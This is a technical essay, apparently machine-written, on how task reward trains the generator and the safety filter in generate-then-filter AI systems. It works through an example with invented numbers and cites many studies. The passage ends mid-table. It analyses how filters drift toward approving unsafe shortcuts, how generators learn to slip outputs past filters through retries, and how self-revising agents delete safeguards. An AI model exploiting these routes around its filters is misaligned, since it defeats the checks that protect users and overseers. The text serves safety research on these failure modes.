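# Credit assignment in generate-then-filter policies: what task reward teaches the generator and the filter

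## What a generate-then-filter system is and how reward reaches its decisions

A generate-then-filter system is an AI system that acts in two steps. A generator proposes an output or action, such as a chat reply, a shell command or a steering movement, and a filter then accepts or rejects it. Only what the filter accepts reaches the user or takes effect. The generator and the filter may be separate models, or one model may do both jobs in turn.

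The filter is there for safety, so its decision should follow a safety label, which is a judgement of whether an output is safe, regardless of how well it does the task. But developers commonly train generators with a task reward, which measures how well the accepted output did the task and contains no information about safety. For example, a coding agent earns the reward when the tests pass, whatever it did to make them pass.

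Credit assignment is the problem of determining which earlier decisions a reward should make more or less likely. In a generate-then-filter system, one of those decisions is the filter's decision whether to accept the generator's output. The developer's training setup determines whether task reward influences that decision.

### Where such systems run

Companies put filters on chat models to catch harmful replies. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a filter with two stages. On every exchange, a probe that uses little compute reads the chat model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing text) and sends anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation. In a month of traffic to Anthropic's chat model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic trained the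 first generation of these classifiers on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed, so their training signal was a kind of safety label, not task reward.

In coding agents, which run commands on a user's computer, the filter screens actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter that OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex. By default, Codex works inside a sandbox, where it can read files, edit one designated area and run local commands. To do anything else, it must file a request, which a separate Codex agent approves or denies after weighing the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 10,000 actions led to 720 requests, of which the reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After those denials,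 Codex found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

Trębacz and colleagues give a reason for separating the reviewer from the main agent. OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, and they write that this creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewer only judges whether a proposed action should run. A separate model call keeps the two decisions apart at run time, but the account does not describe how OpenAI trained the reviewing model (GPT-5.4 Thinking), so it is unclear whether task reward shaped its weights. On synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, where an agent goes beyond what the user authorised, but OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

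Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a comparable filter. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (its commands and requests to other software). Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that it cannot influence the classifier to make a bad decision. Anthropic reports false rejects, where the filter blocks a safe action, for 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It reports false accepts, where the filter lets an unsafe action through, for 17% of real overeager actions, but that is only about nine misses in a test set of 52.

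Filters of this kind now make decisions that people used to make. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one planted dangerous command during a coding session. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code.

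A model can also check its own answer. It writes a draft and then a verdict on the draft, and the surrounding software releases the draft only if the verdict is favourable. The same weights serve as both generator and filter.

In robotics, the filter can usually act as well as veto. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, divide a safety filter into three parts: a monitor that checks each action the task controller proposes, a fallback policy that keeps the robot within a safe region, and an intervention scheme that overrides the proposed action when the monitor flags it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that the power to intervene distinguishes a filter from an alarm. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the same pattern in self-driving cars, where a separate onboard layer checks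 every trajectory the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo adds that this layer also draws on reinforcement learning (training by reward), but doesn't state what the reward was.

### What a rejection leads to

The rejection payoff is what the system earns when the filter rejects. It matters for training because accepting is worthwhile only if it earns more than rejecting. The rejection payoff depends on what happens after the rejection, and deployed systems show three possibilities.

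The system may refuse. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a current Claude model refuses, the developer receives a normal response marked as a refusal, sometimes before any text and sometimes partway through a reply. A refusal doesn't complete the task, so its reward is usually zero.

After a rejection, the system may try again. The same documentation describes how developers can have a declined request sent automatically to another Claude model. In coding agents, the same generator tries again. Anthropic returns each denial to Claude with the reason and an instruction to find a safer path, and hands control to a person after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. When the system retries, the value of a rejection is the expected value of the next attempt, which can be well above zero.

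The system may carry out a safe substitute for the proposed action. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a robot's task policy proposes an action, and the filter passes it unchanged if it meets a learned safety constraint. Otherwise, the filter searches for the closest action that does, and hands over to a fallback policy if it finds none. Substitution complicates credit assignment because the reward measures the results of the action the robot executed, which differs from the one the generator proposed.

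### The notation and a running example

*Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) formalizes the two steps for language models. A generator produces an output for a given context, a classifier scores how unsafe the output appears, and the filter rejects the output if the score reaches a threshold. With a hard threshold, the output fully determines the decision. But a language model that writes "approve" or "deny" samples its verdict, so it may judge the same output differently on two occasions.

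Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the output and $d$ the decision, which is either accept or reject. The generator produces $y$ with probability $G(y \mid x)$, and the filter makes decision $d$ with probability $F(d \mid x, y)$. The pass probability of an output is $F(\text{accept} \mid x, y)$, which is 0 or 1 if the filter uses a hard threshold and can lie anywhere in between if it samples its decision. Reward-based training works by making sampled decisions more or less likely, so it can adjust the filter's decisions directly only if they are sampled.

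The later arithmetic uses a small example with invented numbers, so its results are derivations, not experimental findings. Suppose a generator can produce three kinds of output: a safe answer that does part of the task, an unsafe shortcut that does all of it, and a useless answer that is harmless and earns nothing. The shortcut resembles an incident logged by Anthropic, in which an agent retried a deployment with a flag that skips verification after a check failed.

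| Output | Share of proposals | Task reward on acceptance | Initial pass probability | Proposed and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer | 70% | 0.5 | 95% | 66.5% |
| Unsafe shortcut | 20% | 1.0 | 5% | 1.0% |
| Useless answer | 10% | 0 | 95% | 9.5% |

The filter starts out as a good safety filter. It accepts useless answers as readily as safe ones, which is correct because the safety label concerns harm and useless answers cause none. It accepts 77% of proposals and rejects 23%. Each rejection is a refusal and receives a reward of 0. The average reward per episode (one pass from input to final result) is therefore 0.665 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.3425.

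Without the filter, the average task reward would be 0.55. The filter lowers it by 0.2075. Blocking unsafe shortcuts, which is the filter's purpose, accounts for 0.19 of that, and mistakenly rejecting safe answers accounts for the rest. If the system made a fresh attempt after each rejection, with no limit on attempts, the expected reward after a rejection would rise from 0 to 0.3425 / 0.77, or about 0.44.

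### How a reward becomes an update

Most training of this kind uses a policy gradient. The system samples its decisions and receives a reward at the end, and the training rule raises the probability of those decisions in proportion to the reward. If every reward is positive, the rule pushes up every decision the system tries, and better decisions gain ground only because they are pushed up more. Developers therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward. Decisions then become more likely if they led to a reward above the baseline and less likely if they led to one below it. As long as the baseline does not depend on the decision being adjusted, subtracting it leaves the average direction of training unchanged and makes individual updates less noisy.

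An episode in a generate-then-filter system contains a generation followed by an accept decision, so its probability is the product $G \times F$. The policy gradient works with the logarithm of that probability, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Applied to the two steps, the standard rule becomes (a derivation, not a published result):

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R - b)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log G(y \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log F(d \mid x, y)\big]$$

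$\theta$ is the set of weights being trained, $\Delta\theta$ the change to them, $\eta$ the step size, $R$ the reward and $b$ the baseline. Each $\nabla_\theta \log$ term is the direction to move the weights to make its decision more likely. The advantage, $R - b$, multiplies both terms, so the generation and the accept decision receive the same credit, regardless of which was responsible for the result.

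Suppose the generator proposes a safe answer and the filter accepts it. The reward is 0.5 and the baseline is the average reward, 0.3425, so the advantage is +0.1575. Training applies this same multiplier to the generator's choice of a safe answer and the filter's decision to accept it. The two probabilities may still change by different amounts, because each change also depends on how likely the decision already was.

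Language models make this more extreme, since each token they write (a word or part of a word) counts as a decision. Zhang (2026) notes in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, that two common methods, REINFORCE and GRPO, give every token in an episode the same advantage. REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient method. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If the verdict is a single token at the end of a long answer, it gets the same credit as each of the thousands of tokens before it.

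Zhang calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter episodes. It becomes less informative as episodes grow, because a wrong tool call at turn 3 draws the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Agents commonly take ten to a hundred turns or more on a task. Some methods, such as PPO, estimate a separate baseline for each token, so the credit varies along the episode. But they still subtract those baselines from a single outcome reward, unless the developer adds another signal or a finer method of credit assignment.

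### Two meanings of "only generation is rewarded"

A developer who reports that only generation is rewarded may be describing how the system is scored or how its weights are updated. The effect on the filter depends on which one the developer means.

As a statement about scoring, it means that the reward depends only on the quality of the output, and nobody grades the accept decision itself. The update still covers that decision, so both terms in the bracket remain, and task success trains the filter too.

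As a statement about updating, it means the developer has left the accept decision out of the training update. This is gradient masking, which deletes the $F$ term from the formula. The filter then receives no direct signal about task success or safety.

At the start of training in the running example, the generator proposes the unsafe shortcut and the filter accepts it in 1% of episodes. The reward in such an episode is 1.0 and the advantage is +0.6575, more than four times the advantage of an accepted safe answer. If the update covers both decisions, it makes the generator more likely to propose the shortcut and the filter more likely to accept it. Repeated updates like this can produce filter drift, in which the accept decision comes to follow something other than the safety label. If the developer masks the accept decision and the filter has its own weights, the episode affects the generator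 in the same way, but the filter continues to accept 5% of shortcuts.

Keeping a separate filter fixed has the same effect as masking it. Ball and Haupt, for example, train the generator with GRPO and keep the safety classifier fixed. The classifier's score is still part of the reward, so it influences what the generator learns.

Whether reward trains the filter's decisions depends on which tokens the training code includes in the update. Knowing that the reward scores only the final output is not enough to tell. Training code usually excludes the prompt and any text returned by tools, because the model wrote neither. It includes a verdict that the model wrote itself unless someone deliberately excludes it.

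Masking also guarantees less when the generator and the filter share weights. It leaves a filter with its own weights unchanged, but with shared weights, an update computed only from the generator's tokens still changes the weights that produce the verdict. The pass probabilities can therefore change even though no reward was assigned to the accept decision.

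## What the filter learns from task reward

Task reward trains a filter directly if the filter has its own weights and the developer includes its sampled verdicts in the training update. The formulas and numbers below are derived here unless the text credits a named work. They assume the generator stays fixed, with proposals that are 70% safe answers, 20% unsafe shortcuts and 10% useless answers.

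### The gradient on the accept decision

Let $p(y)$ be the pass probability of output $y$, $r(y)$ its task reward on acceptance and $v$ the rejection payoff. The filter earns $r(y)$ when it accepts and $v$ when it rejects, so the expected reward over the generator's proposals is

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim G}\big[p(y)\,r(y) + (1-p(y))\,v\big] = v + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim G}\big[p(y)\,(r(y)-v)\big]$$

When a rejection is a refusal, $v$ is a constant, and the filter's weights $\phi$ affect $J$ only through the pass probabilities:

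$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim G}\big[(r(y)-v)\,\nabla_\phi\, p(y)\big]$$

The policy gradient gives the same answer. The gradient estimate is $(r(y)-b)\nabla_\phi \log p(y)$ after an accept and $(v-b)\nabla_\phi \log (1-p(y))$ after a reject. Weighting each estimate by its probability and adding them gives $(r(y)-v)\nabla_\phi\,p(y)$, and the baseline $b$ cancels.

This expression does not include the safety label. The push toward accepting an output is proportional to its task reward minus the rejection payoff, whether the output is harmless or dangerous. Safety affects the filter's training only through its correlation with task reward. For example, a destructive command that also breaks the tests earns zero task reward, so a filter with a positive rejection payoff will learn to reject it for failing the tests.

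Even perfect credit assignment would not change what the filter learns, though it would reduce the noise in training. Zhang defines the credit of a decision as the expected difference in reward between that decision and a reference decision, starting from the same state. For an accept decision with rejection as the reference, that difference is $r(y)-v$.

Since $J$ is linear in each pass probability, the best filter under this reward accepts every output with a higher reward than rejecting and rejects every output with a lower one. It is therefore a quality filter with threshold $v$.

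In the running example, a refusal earns 0, so training pushes the pass probabilities of safe answers and shortcuts, which earn more, toward 100%. Useless answers also earn 0, so the filter gets no gradient on them and their pass probability stays at 95%. Over training, the unsafe share of accepted outputs rises from 1.3% to about 20% (0.2 out of 0.995), and the average reward rises from 0.3425 to 0.55, the same as with no filter.

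Raising the reward for rejection makes the filter stricter about task reward, which can defeat a developer's attempt to make it more cautious. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that adjusting the reward for "I don't know" gave direct control over how models traded accuracy against wrong answers. In the running example, however, with any rejection reward between 0.5 and 1.0, the best filter rejects safe answers and accepts only shortcuts. Above 1.0, it rejects everything.

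### When a rejection leads to another attempt

Allowing retries raises the rejection payoff, even if no one sets that payoff directly. Suppose the system may make one fresh attempt after a rejection, and a second rejection is a refusal worth 0. The trained filter then has no reason to reject anything on the last attempt, so that attempt is worth the generator's average reward, 0.55. The rejection payoff on the first attempt is therefore 0.55 rather than 0.

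A safe answer earns 0.5, less than the 0.55 expected from another draw, so the filter rejects it and the generator tries again. The filter rejects useless answers for the same reason and keeps the shortcut, which earns 1.0. It therefore accepts a shortcut on the first draw in 20% of episodes. In the other 80%, it accepts whatever the second draw gives, which is a shortcut a fifth of the time. This makes 20% + 16% = 36% of executed outputs unsafe, compared with 20% without the filter. The average reward rises from 0.55 to 0.64, so the filter is an improvement by the only measure used in training.

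This is a stopping rule that accepts an output when its value exceeds the expected value of continuing. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) uses a classical stopping problem, Pandora's Box, to decide how many responses a language model should generate. Each box holds a random reward and has a cost to open. Weitzman's solution from the 1970s sets a threshold at which the expected excess reward from one more box equals the cost of opening it.

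The same threshold describes a trained filter with unlimited retries. Let each new attempt cost $c$ in reward and let $\tau$ be the threshold. While $\tau$ lies between 0.5 and 1.0, only the shortcut exceeds it, so

$$0.2\,(1-\tau) = c, \qquad \tau = 1 - 5c$$

When the penalty per attempt is below 0.1, the threshold stays above 0.5, so the filter rejects every safe answer and accepts only shortcuts. All executed outputs are then unsafe. When the penalty is between 0.1 and 0.55, the filter accepts both safe answers and shortcuts, and 22% of executed outputs are unsafe. Weitzman's decision-maker can return to an earlier box, while a filter usually can't return to an earlier output, but this difference doesn't change the threshold when there are unlimited draws from the same distribution.

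| What follows a rejection | What the filter accepts | Unsafe share of executed outputs | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, before training | Most safe and useless answers | 1.3% | 0.34 |
| Refusal, after training | Anything that earns reward, and most useless answers | 20% | 0.55 |
| One retry, after training | Shortcuts, then anything on the last attempt | 36% | 0.64 |
| Two retries, after training | Shortcuts, then anything on the last attempt | 49% | 0.71 |
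| Unlimited retries costing under 0.1 each, after training | Only shortcuts | 100% | 1.0 before costs |

The result for limited retries depends on the filter's input including the attempt number. Without it, a filter that allows one retry must apply the same rule to both attempts. The best rule is then to accept safe answers and shortcuts and reject only useless answers, which gives an unsafe share of about 22% and an average reward of 0.605. The result also assumes that the second draw resembles the first, but a generator that receives the reason for a denial may propose something safer. If every retry produced a safe answer, the unsafe share would return to 20%, because the filter would still accept every shortcut proposed on the first attempt.

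### Evidence from related systems

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a separate safety filter on task reward alone and measures its false accepts. The claim that such a filter drifts therefore rests on the derivation and on experiments with related systems, most of which use one model both to act and to decide whether to act.

The closest match is a trained decision to answer or abstain. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on trivia questions with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, a penalty for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They restricted the first token to a choice between answering and refusing, so the model made the decision by sampling a single token. They mixed questions the model usually got right with questions it usually got wrong, in proportions that gave answering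 everything a negative average reward.

Within ten updates, the 1.5-billion-parameter model almost stopped answering. On 500 held-out questions from the easy group, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008, although it was still right 94–97% of the time when forced to answer. When Che and colleagues repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. They also ran this control once with a 7-billion-parameter model, which initially answered about half of such questions. That figure rose to 0.93 within ten updates, and soon afterward the model answered all of them.

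The model's decision whether to answer changed quickly with reward, in both directions. Penalties on hard questions also made the model stop answering easy ones. But the model was judging correctness, so answering an easy question was the right decision and the control run did no harm. The same weights produced both the decisions and the answers.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) comes closer to showing the loss of refusals that were wanted. Shi and colleagues trained four models on solvable maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". This is the refusal case above with a rejection payoff of 0. Refusal rates on unanswerable questions fell by more than 80% in some cases. After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused none of the unanswerable word problems in one test set, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct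 refused 8%. When Shi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusing them, the two models refused 79% and 85% respectively, while a small maths model recovered to only 4%.

Harmful requests show a similar pattern. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) studied agents that search the web before answering. Before fine-tuning, these agents gave harmful outputs up to twice as often as the same language models without search. Reinforcement learning on answer accuracy raised this to as much as three times. The agents' decision to search was strongly associated with harm, but they had no separate filter, so the experiment does not isolate an accept decision.

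Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks much like the running example, where an agent can finish the job within stated rules but earns more reward by breaking them. On one task, the agent could do more work by making more calls to an external service than the user had authorised. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B on task reward alone, with such conflicts in only 25% of the training tasks. After 128 updates, the model broke the rule and earned more reward than any compliant run could in 97.9% of attempts. This shows that task reward can strongly favour rule-breaking that increases reward, but the agent in this experiment acted directly, without a filter.

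Something similar can happen without gradients. Some agents improve themselves by rewriting their prompts and rules, keeping a rewrite if it raises their score on a batch of tasks. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) tested this kind of procedure by proposing to delete one written safeguard at a time and recording which deletions it kept. In a simulated operations service, one rule required the agent to ask an entry's owner before deleting the entry. For three of the models, this was the only rule that prevented harm by itself. When a tight step limit made it harder to complete tasks while following the safeguards, a procedure that required a statistically significant gain in task success still accepted 15 of 20 proposals to delete this rule.

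In another environment, where deletions hardly affected success, the same significance test accepted only 4% of them. So and colleagues also found that larger test batches let the procedure delete safeguards that reduced task success only slightly, because it could detect smaller gains. These results concern selection among edited texts, so they apply most directly to a filter made of written instructions, which a developer may revise repeatedly to raise a task score.

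Systems that give the filter a safety signal do not test the claim. *FAITH* (2026), for example, trains a robot's filter on estimates from a separate safety critic, and only the task policy learns from task reward. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to check its plan before acting, but the reward includes a judge's preference for the safer of two runs.

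### How fast the filter drifts

The gradient fixes the direction of training, but its size depends on how often the filter already makes the mistake. Let $z(y)$ be the log-odds of accepting output $y$, the quantity that a typical classifier computes before converting it to a probability. The gradient on it is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z(y)} = G(y)\,p(y)\,\big(1-p(y)\big)\,\big(r(y)-v\big)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ peaks at 0.25 when the filter's pass probability $p$ is 50%, and falls to 0.0475 at 5% and about 0.001 at 0.1%. A filter that almost never accepts shortcuts therefore gets very little gradient on them. Che and colleagues derive the same factor for their answering decision.

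The filter's gradient depends on its own false accepts. When it rejects a shortcut, the system receives the rejection payoff, and the reward the shortcut would have earned is not observed. The reward of 1.0 appears only in episodes where the filter accepts a shortcut.

If the log-odds for shortcuts could move independently of everything else, the time to reach a pass probability of 50% would be roughly inversely proportional to the starting probability. A filter that starts at 0.5% would take about eight times as long as one that starts at 5%. The change would also start slowly and speed up, with almost half of the time from 5% to 50% spent between 5% and 10%. Little movement early in a run is therefore weak evidence about where the run will end.

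Real filters reuse the same weights for different outputs, which weakens the protection that rarity gives. Suppose the filter has one adjustable offset that raises or lowers the log-odds of accepting every output. At the start of the running example, safe answers contribute 0.7 × 0.0475 × 0.5 = 0.0166 to the gradient on that offset, and shortcuts contribute 0.2 × 0.0475 × 1.0 = 0.0095. Nearly two thirds of the push toward accepting comes from correctly accepted safe answers, and that push also makes shortcuts more likely to pass. The filter could therefore become more likely to pass shortcuts even if it never accepted one during training. Shi and colleagues saw a comparable effect when their models stopped refusing unanswerable questions after training only on solvable ones.

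The training algorithm also matters. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose the system makes $G$ attempts at a prompt, all proposing shortcuts, and the filter refuses all but one. Che and colleagues show that the accepted attempt then gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, whatever the size of its reward. In a group of 16 that is about 3.9, compared with 0.94 without the division for a reward of 1. GRPO thus amplifies the rare false accepts from which the filter would otherwise learn slowly.

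The starting error rate is also a poor guide to the outcome because it doesn't show which behaviours trigger the errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examines models trained against verifiers that wrongly mark some answers as correct, and finds that the damage depended mainly on how often the model already showed the behaviour that triggered the error and how well that behaviour matched the true reward. One verifier started with a lower false-positive rate than another but produced worse results, because its errors all pushed the model's answers in one direction. Shen likewise found tasks where the starting model showed no profitable violations in the recorded attempts but the trained model did.

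### Penalising unsafe outcomes

One reply is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an unsafe output takes effect. This brings safety back into the filter's gradient, but only as far as someone detects the harm. If the penalty is $\lambda$ and the chance of detection is $q$, accepting an unsafe output earns $r - q\lambda$ on average. The filter learns to reject it only if

$$q\,\lambda > r - v$$

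For the shortcut, if a refusal is worth 0, the penalty times the detection probability must exceed 1. If monitoring catches a quarter of unsafe outcomes, the penalty must exceed 4, four times the largest task reward in the example.

Shen derives a related condition for agents that can always finish the task within the rules. The penalty must exceed the gap between the best rule-breaking reward and the best compliant one. The condition omits detection probability because the test environments record every violation. In those environments, training with a penalty of 1 raised safe completion from 53.1% to 89.1% on 32 unseen tasks, but it only partly reversed violations that a model had already learned. In a deployment that catches a quarter of violations, the same penalty would average 0.25 per violation.

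An average detection rate can also hide what the filter learns. Suppose monitoring catches half of one kind of shortcut and none of another, and the generator proposes both equally often. The average is still 25%. With a penalty of 8, the filter learns to reject the first kind and accept the second, and a larger penalty doesn't change that. About 11% of accepted outputs would be unsafe, and monitoring would catch none of them. False alarms can also make safe answers worth less than a refusal. With a penalty of 4, this happens when the monitor flags more than one safe answer in eight.

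Even a large enough penalty can fail under GRPO. Che and colleagues show that when accepted answers are so rare that a group contains at most one, only the sign of the reward affects the update, and the size of the penalty has no effect. They confirmed this by training a small decision head on a frozen model, where changing the penalty made no difference when accepted answers were this rare.

Suppose 25% of false accepts are detected, and all the other attempts in a group end in refusals. The lone false accept gets a positive advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$ three times in four, when it goes undetected, and a negative advantage of the same size one time in four. On average, this pushes the filter toward accepting, whether the penalty is 5 or 500. Once several attempts in a group get through, the size of the penalty matters again and the push reverses. By Che and colleagues' analysis, the two effects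 balance at a pass probability on the order of $1/G$, or a few percent in groups of 16. Subtracting the group average without dividing by the spread avoids this problem.

### Holding the filter close to its starting point

Many developers add a KL penalty to the training objective. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and here it compares the trained filter's accept probabilities with the original filter's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much each unit of divergence costs. For a given output, the filter maximises

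$$p\,(r-v) - \beta\Big[p\log\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\Big]$$

where $p_0$ is the original pass probability. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r-v}{\beta}\Big)$$

The odds of acceptance are multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Che and colleagues reach the same result for the decision whether to answer, when training can adjust it separately for each prompt.

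The filter initially passes the shortcut with a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. At $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and the pass probability settles at 28%. The unsafe share of accepted outputs then rises from 1.3% to 6.7%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000 and the pass probability exceeds 99%. Keeping it below 10% would require a $\beta$ of at least 1.3. Che and colleagues put typical values for language models between 0.001 and 0.05 for rewards on a similar scale. At those values, a KL penalty does almost nothing to limit the final pass probability.

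The penalty also does not delay the start of learning, because its gradient is zero while the filter is still at its original probabilities. Che and colleagues show that as the filter moves away from them, the penalty's gradient carries the same factor $p(1-p)$ as the reward's, so this factor weakens both together. A filter trained with a small $\beta$ may still look unchanged after a short run, but this is because the gradient is small and training stopped early, not because of the penalty.

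Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) offer the main opposing evidence in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They tested Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained with automatically checked rewards for maths or code, on five sets of harmful prompts. Safety held steady or improved. They also prove that training with a KL penalty changes average safety by at most the covariance between safety and $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ under the original model, divided by the average of that exponential. If safety and reward are statistically independent, the change is zero.

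A filter cannot meet that condition when it evaluates a shortcut. Rejecting the shortcut is safe and earns 0, while accepting it is unsafe and earns 1, so safety and reward are perfectly opposed. At $\beta = 0.5$, Cho and colleagues' bound for the example is 23 percentage points, equal to the full rise from 5% to 28%, so their theorem is consistent with drift and predicts its size.

Their experiments are more reassuring about training data that contains nothing harmful to approve. A model trained on maths problems can't earn reward by accepting a dangerous output, so there is no direct gradient toward false accepts. Training could still increase false accepts indirectly, through the weights that the generator and filter share, and the evidence on this conflicts. Zhan and colleagues also rewarded correct answers to ordinary questions, but their search agents became more harmful.

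## What the generator learns when the filter is fixed

A developer can rule out filter drift by never updating the filter. Each output's pass probability then stays fixed, and training changes only how often the generator proposes it. This section excludes systems such as *FAITH*, which train the policy and the filter together. As before, formulas and numbers are derivations unless the text credits a named work. The running example starts with the same mix of proposals, and its filter passes 5% of shortcuts and 95% of everything else.

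### When a rejection is a refusal

If a rejection is a refusal worth 0, output $y$ earns its task reward $r(y)$ only when the filter passes it, so the expected reward is

$$J(G) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim G}\big[p(y)\,r(y)\big]$$

The expected reward is linear in the generator's probabilities, so the best generator always proposes the output with the highest product of pass probability and task reward. A safe answer that passes with probability 0.95 and earns 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.475, while a shortcut that passes with probability 0.05 and earns 1.0 has an expected reward of 0.05. The best generator would propose an unsafe output that earns 1.0 over the safe answer only if the unsafe output's pass probability exceeded 0.475.

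The filter reverses which outputs training favours. Suppose the generator has one adjustable score for each kind of output and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. The gradient on each score is $G(y)\,(p(y)\,r(y) - J)$. Without a filter, this is −0.035 for safe answers and +0.09 for shortcuts, so training favours shortcuts. With the filter, it is +0.093 for safe answers and −0.059 for shortcuts, so the generator learns to stop proposing shortcuts. The reward contains no safety label, but the filter's rejections supply that information.

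This protection depends on the size of the rewards. If the shortcut earned a reward of 10 instead of 1, a pass probability of 4.75% would be enough for training to favor it, and the example's filter passes it 5% of the time.

It also depends on each output's pass probability, which can differ greatly from the average. With a hard threshold, a 5% pass rate for shortcuts means that one version in twenty always gets through. Each of those versions earns the full reward of 1.0, twice as much as a safe answer, so the best generator proposes nothing else. Training may take a long time to find them because they start as 1% of proposals, but the filter's low average error rate does not reduce their reward. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2018) in which an agent learned to produce adversarial examples that defeated a learned action filter.

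### What retries change

With a rejection payoff of $v$, which is above 0 when the system can try again, proposing $y$ is worth $v + p(y)\,(r(y)-v)$. The safe answer and the shortcut tie when

$$0.95\,(0.5 - v) = 0.05\,(1 - v), \qquad v \approx 0.472$$

The shortcut is the better proposal above that payoff, because the generator loses little if the filter rejects it and gains a lot if the filter accepts it. Below that payoff, the generator does better by proposing the safe answer.

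A single retry is just enough to cross this threshold if the generator can condition on the attempt number. On the last attempt, the best proposal is a safe answer, worth 0.475. This is also the payoff when the first attempt is rejected, and it exceeds the threshold of 0.472. The best plan is therefore to propose the shortcut first and a safe answer if it is rejected. This gives an expected reward of 0.501, compared with 0.499 for proposing a safe answer both times. A penalty of 0.003 for the retry would remove this advantage, but the advantage grows with the number of attempts. The best plan gets a shortcut past the filter in 9.75% of episodes with three attempts, and in about 62% with twenty.

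With unlimited free retries, the system always ends with an accepted output, and the expected reward becomes the average reward given acceptance:

$$V(G) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim G}[p(y)\,r(y)]}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim G}[p(y)]}$$

A generator that proposes only safe answers scores 0.5, while one that proposes only shortcuts scores 1.0 but needs an average of 20 tries per accepted output. The pass probability doesn't affect the comparison. If the filter passed only one shortcut in a thousand, the shortcut generator would still score higher, but it would need an average of 1,000 tries.

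At the start of such a run, the average accepted reward is 0.44, so training favours both safe answers and shortcuts over useless answers. The filter accepts safe answers far more often than shortcuts, so training raises the score of safe answers more than six times as fast, and the share of shortcuts among proposals falls at first. Once the useless answers are nearly gone, the average accepted reward rises above 0.5, which puts every safe answer below average. Training then begins to replace safe answers with shortcuts.

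Penalizing each try reverses the ranking again. With a penalty of $c$ per try, an output proposed every time is worth $r - c/p$. The safe answer and the shortcut tie at a penalty of about 0.0264, so the safe answer wins at 0.027. A stricter filter needs a smaller penalty, about 0.0005 if it passes one shortcut in a thousand. Stricter filtering therefore does help when tries are penalized, but the generator can learn from the penalty only if it is part of the reward.

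### Which samples enter the update

The same reversal can happen in a system that never retries. A rejected output has no task score, and a developer may simply drop it from the training batch. Suppose the update uses only accepted samples and subtracts their own mean reward, $V$, as the baseline. The average update is then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim G}\big[p(y)\,(r(y)-V)\,\nabla\log G(y)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim G}[p(y)]} = \nabla V(G)$$

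This is exactly the gradient of reward given acceptance, so the generator trains as if it could retry without limit or penalty. The best generator under this objective proposes only the shortcut, which takes 20 tries on average per accepted output. If the deployed system refuses whenever the filter rejects an output, it refuses in 95% of episodes, and every output it executes is unsafe.

A baseline leaves the average direction of training unchanged only if the developer subtracts it from every sample, including those that earned 0. Subtracting $V$ from the rejected samples cancels, on average, the effect of subtracting it from the accepted ones, so dropping the rejected samples while using a baseline changes that direction. If the developer drops them and uses no baseline, the update points in the direction of $\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[p\,r]$, and training again follows the refusal objective. Keeping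 the rejected samples in the batch with a reward of 0 gives the same direction and allows a baseline.

| Training arrangement | Value of always proposing the safe answer | Value of always proposing the shortcut | Best generator proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal after rejection, all samples | 0.475 | 0.05 | Safe answers |
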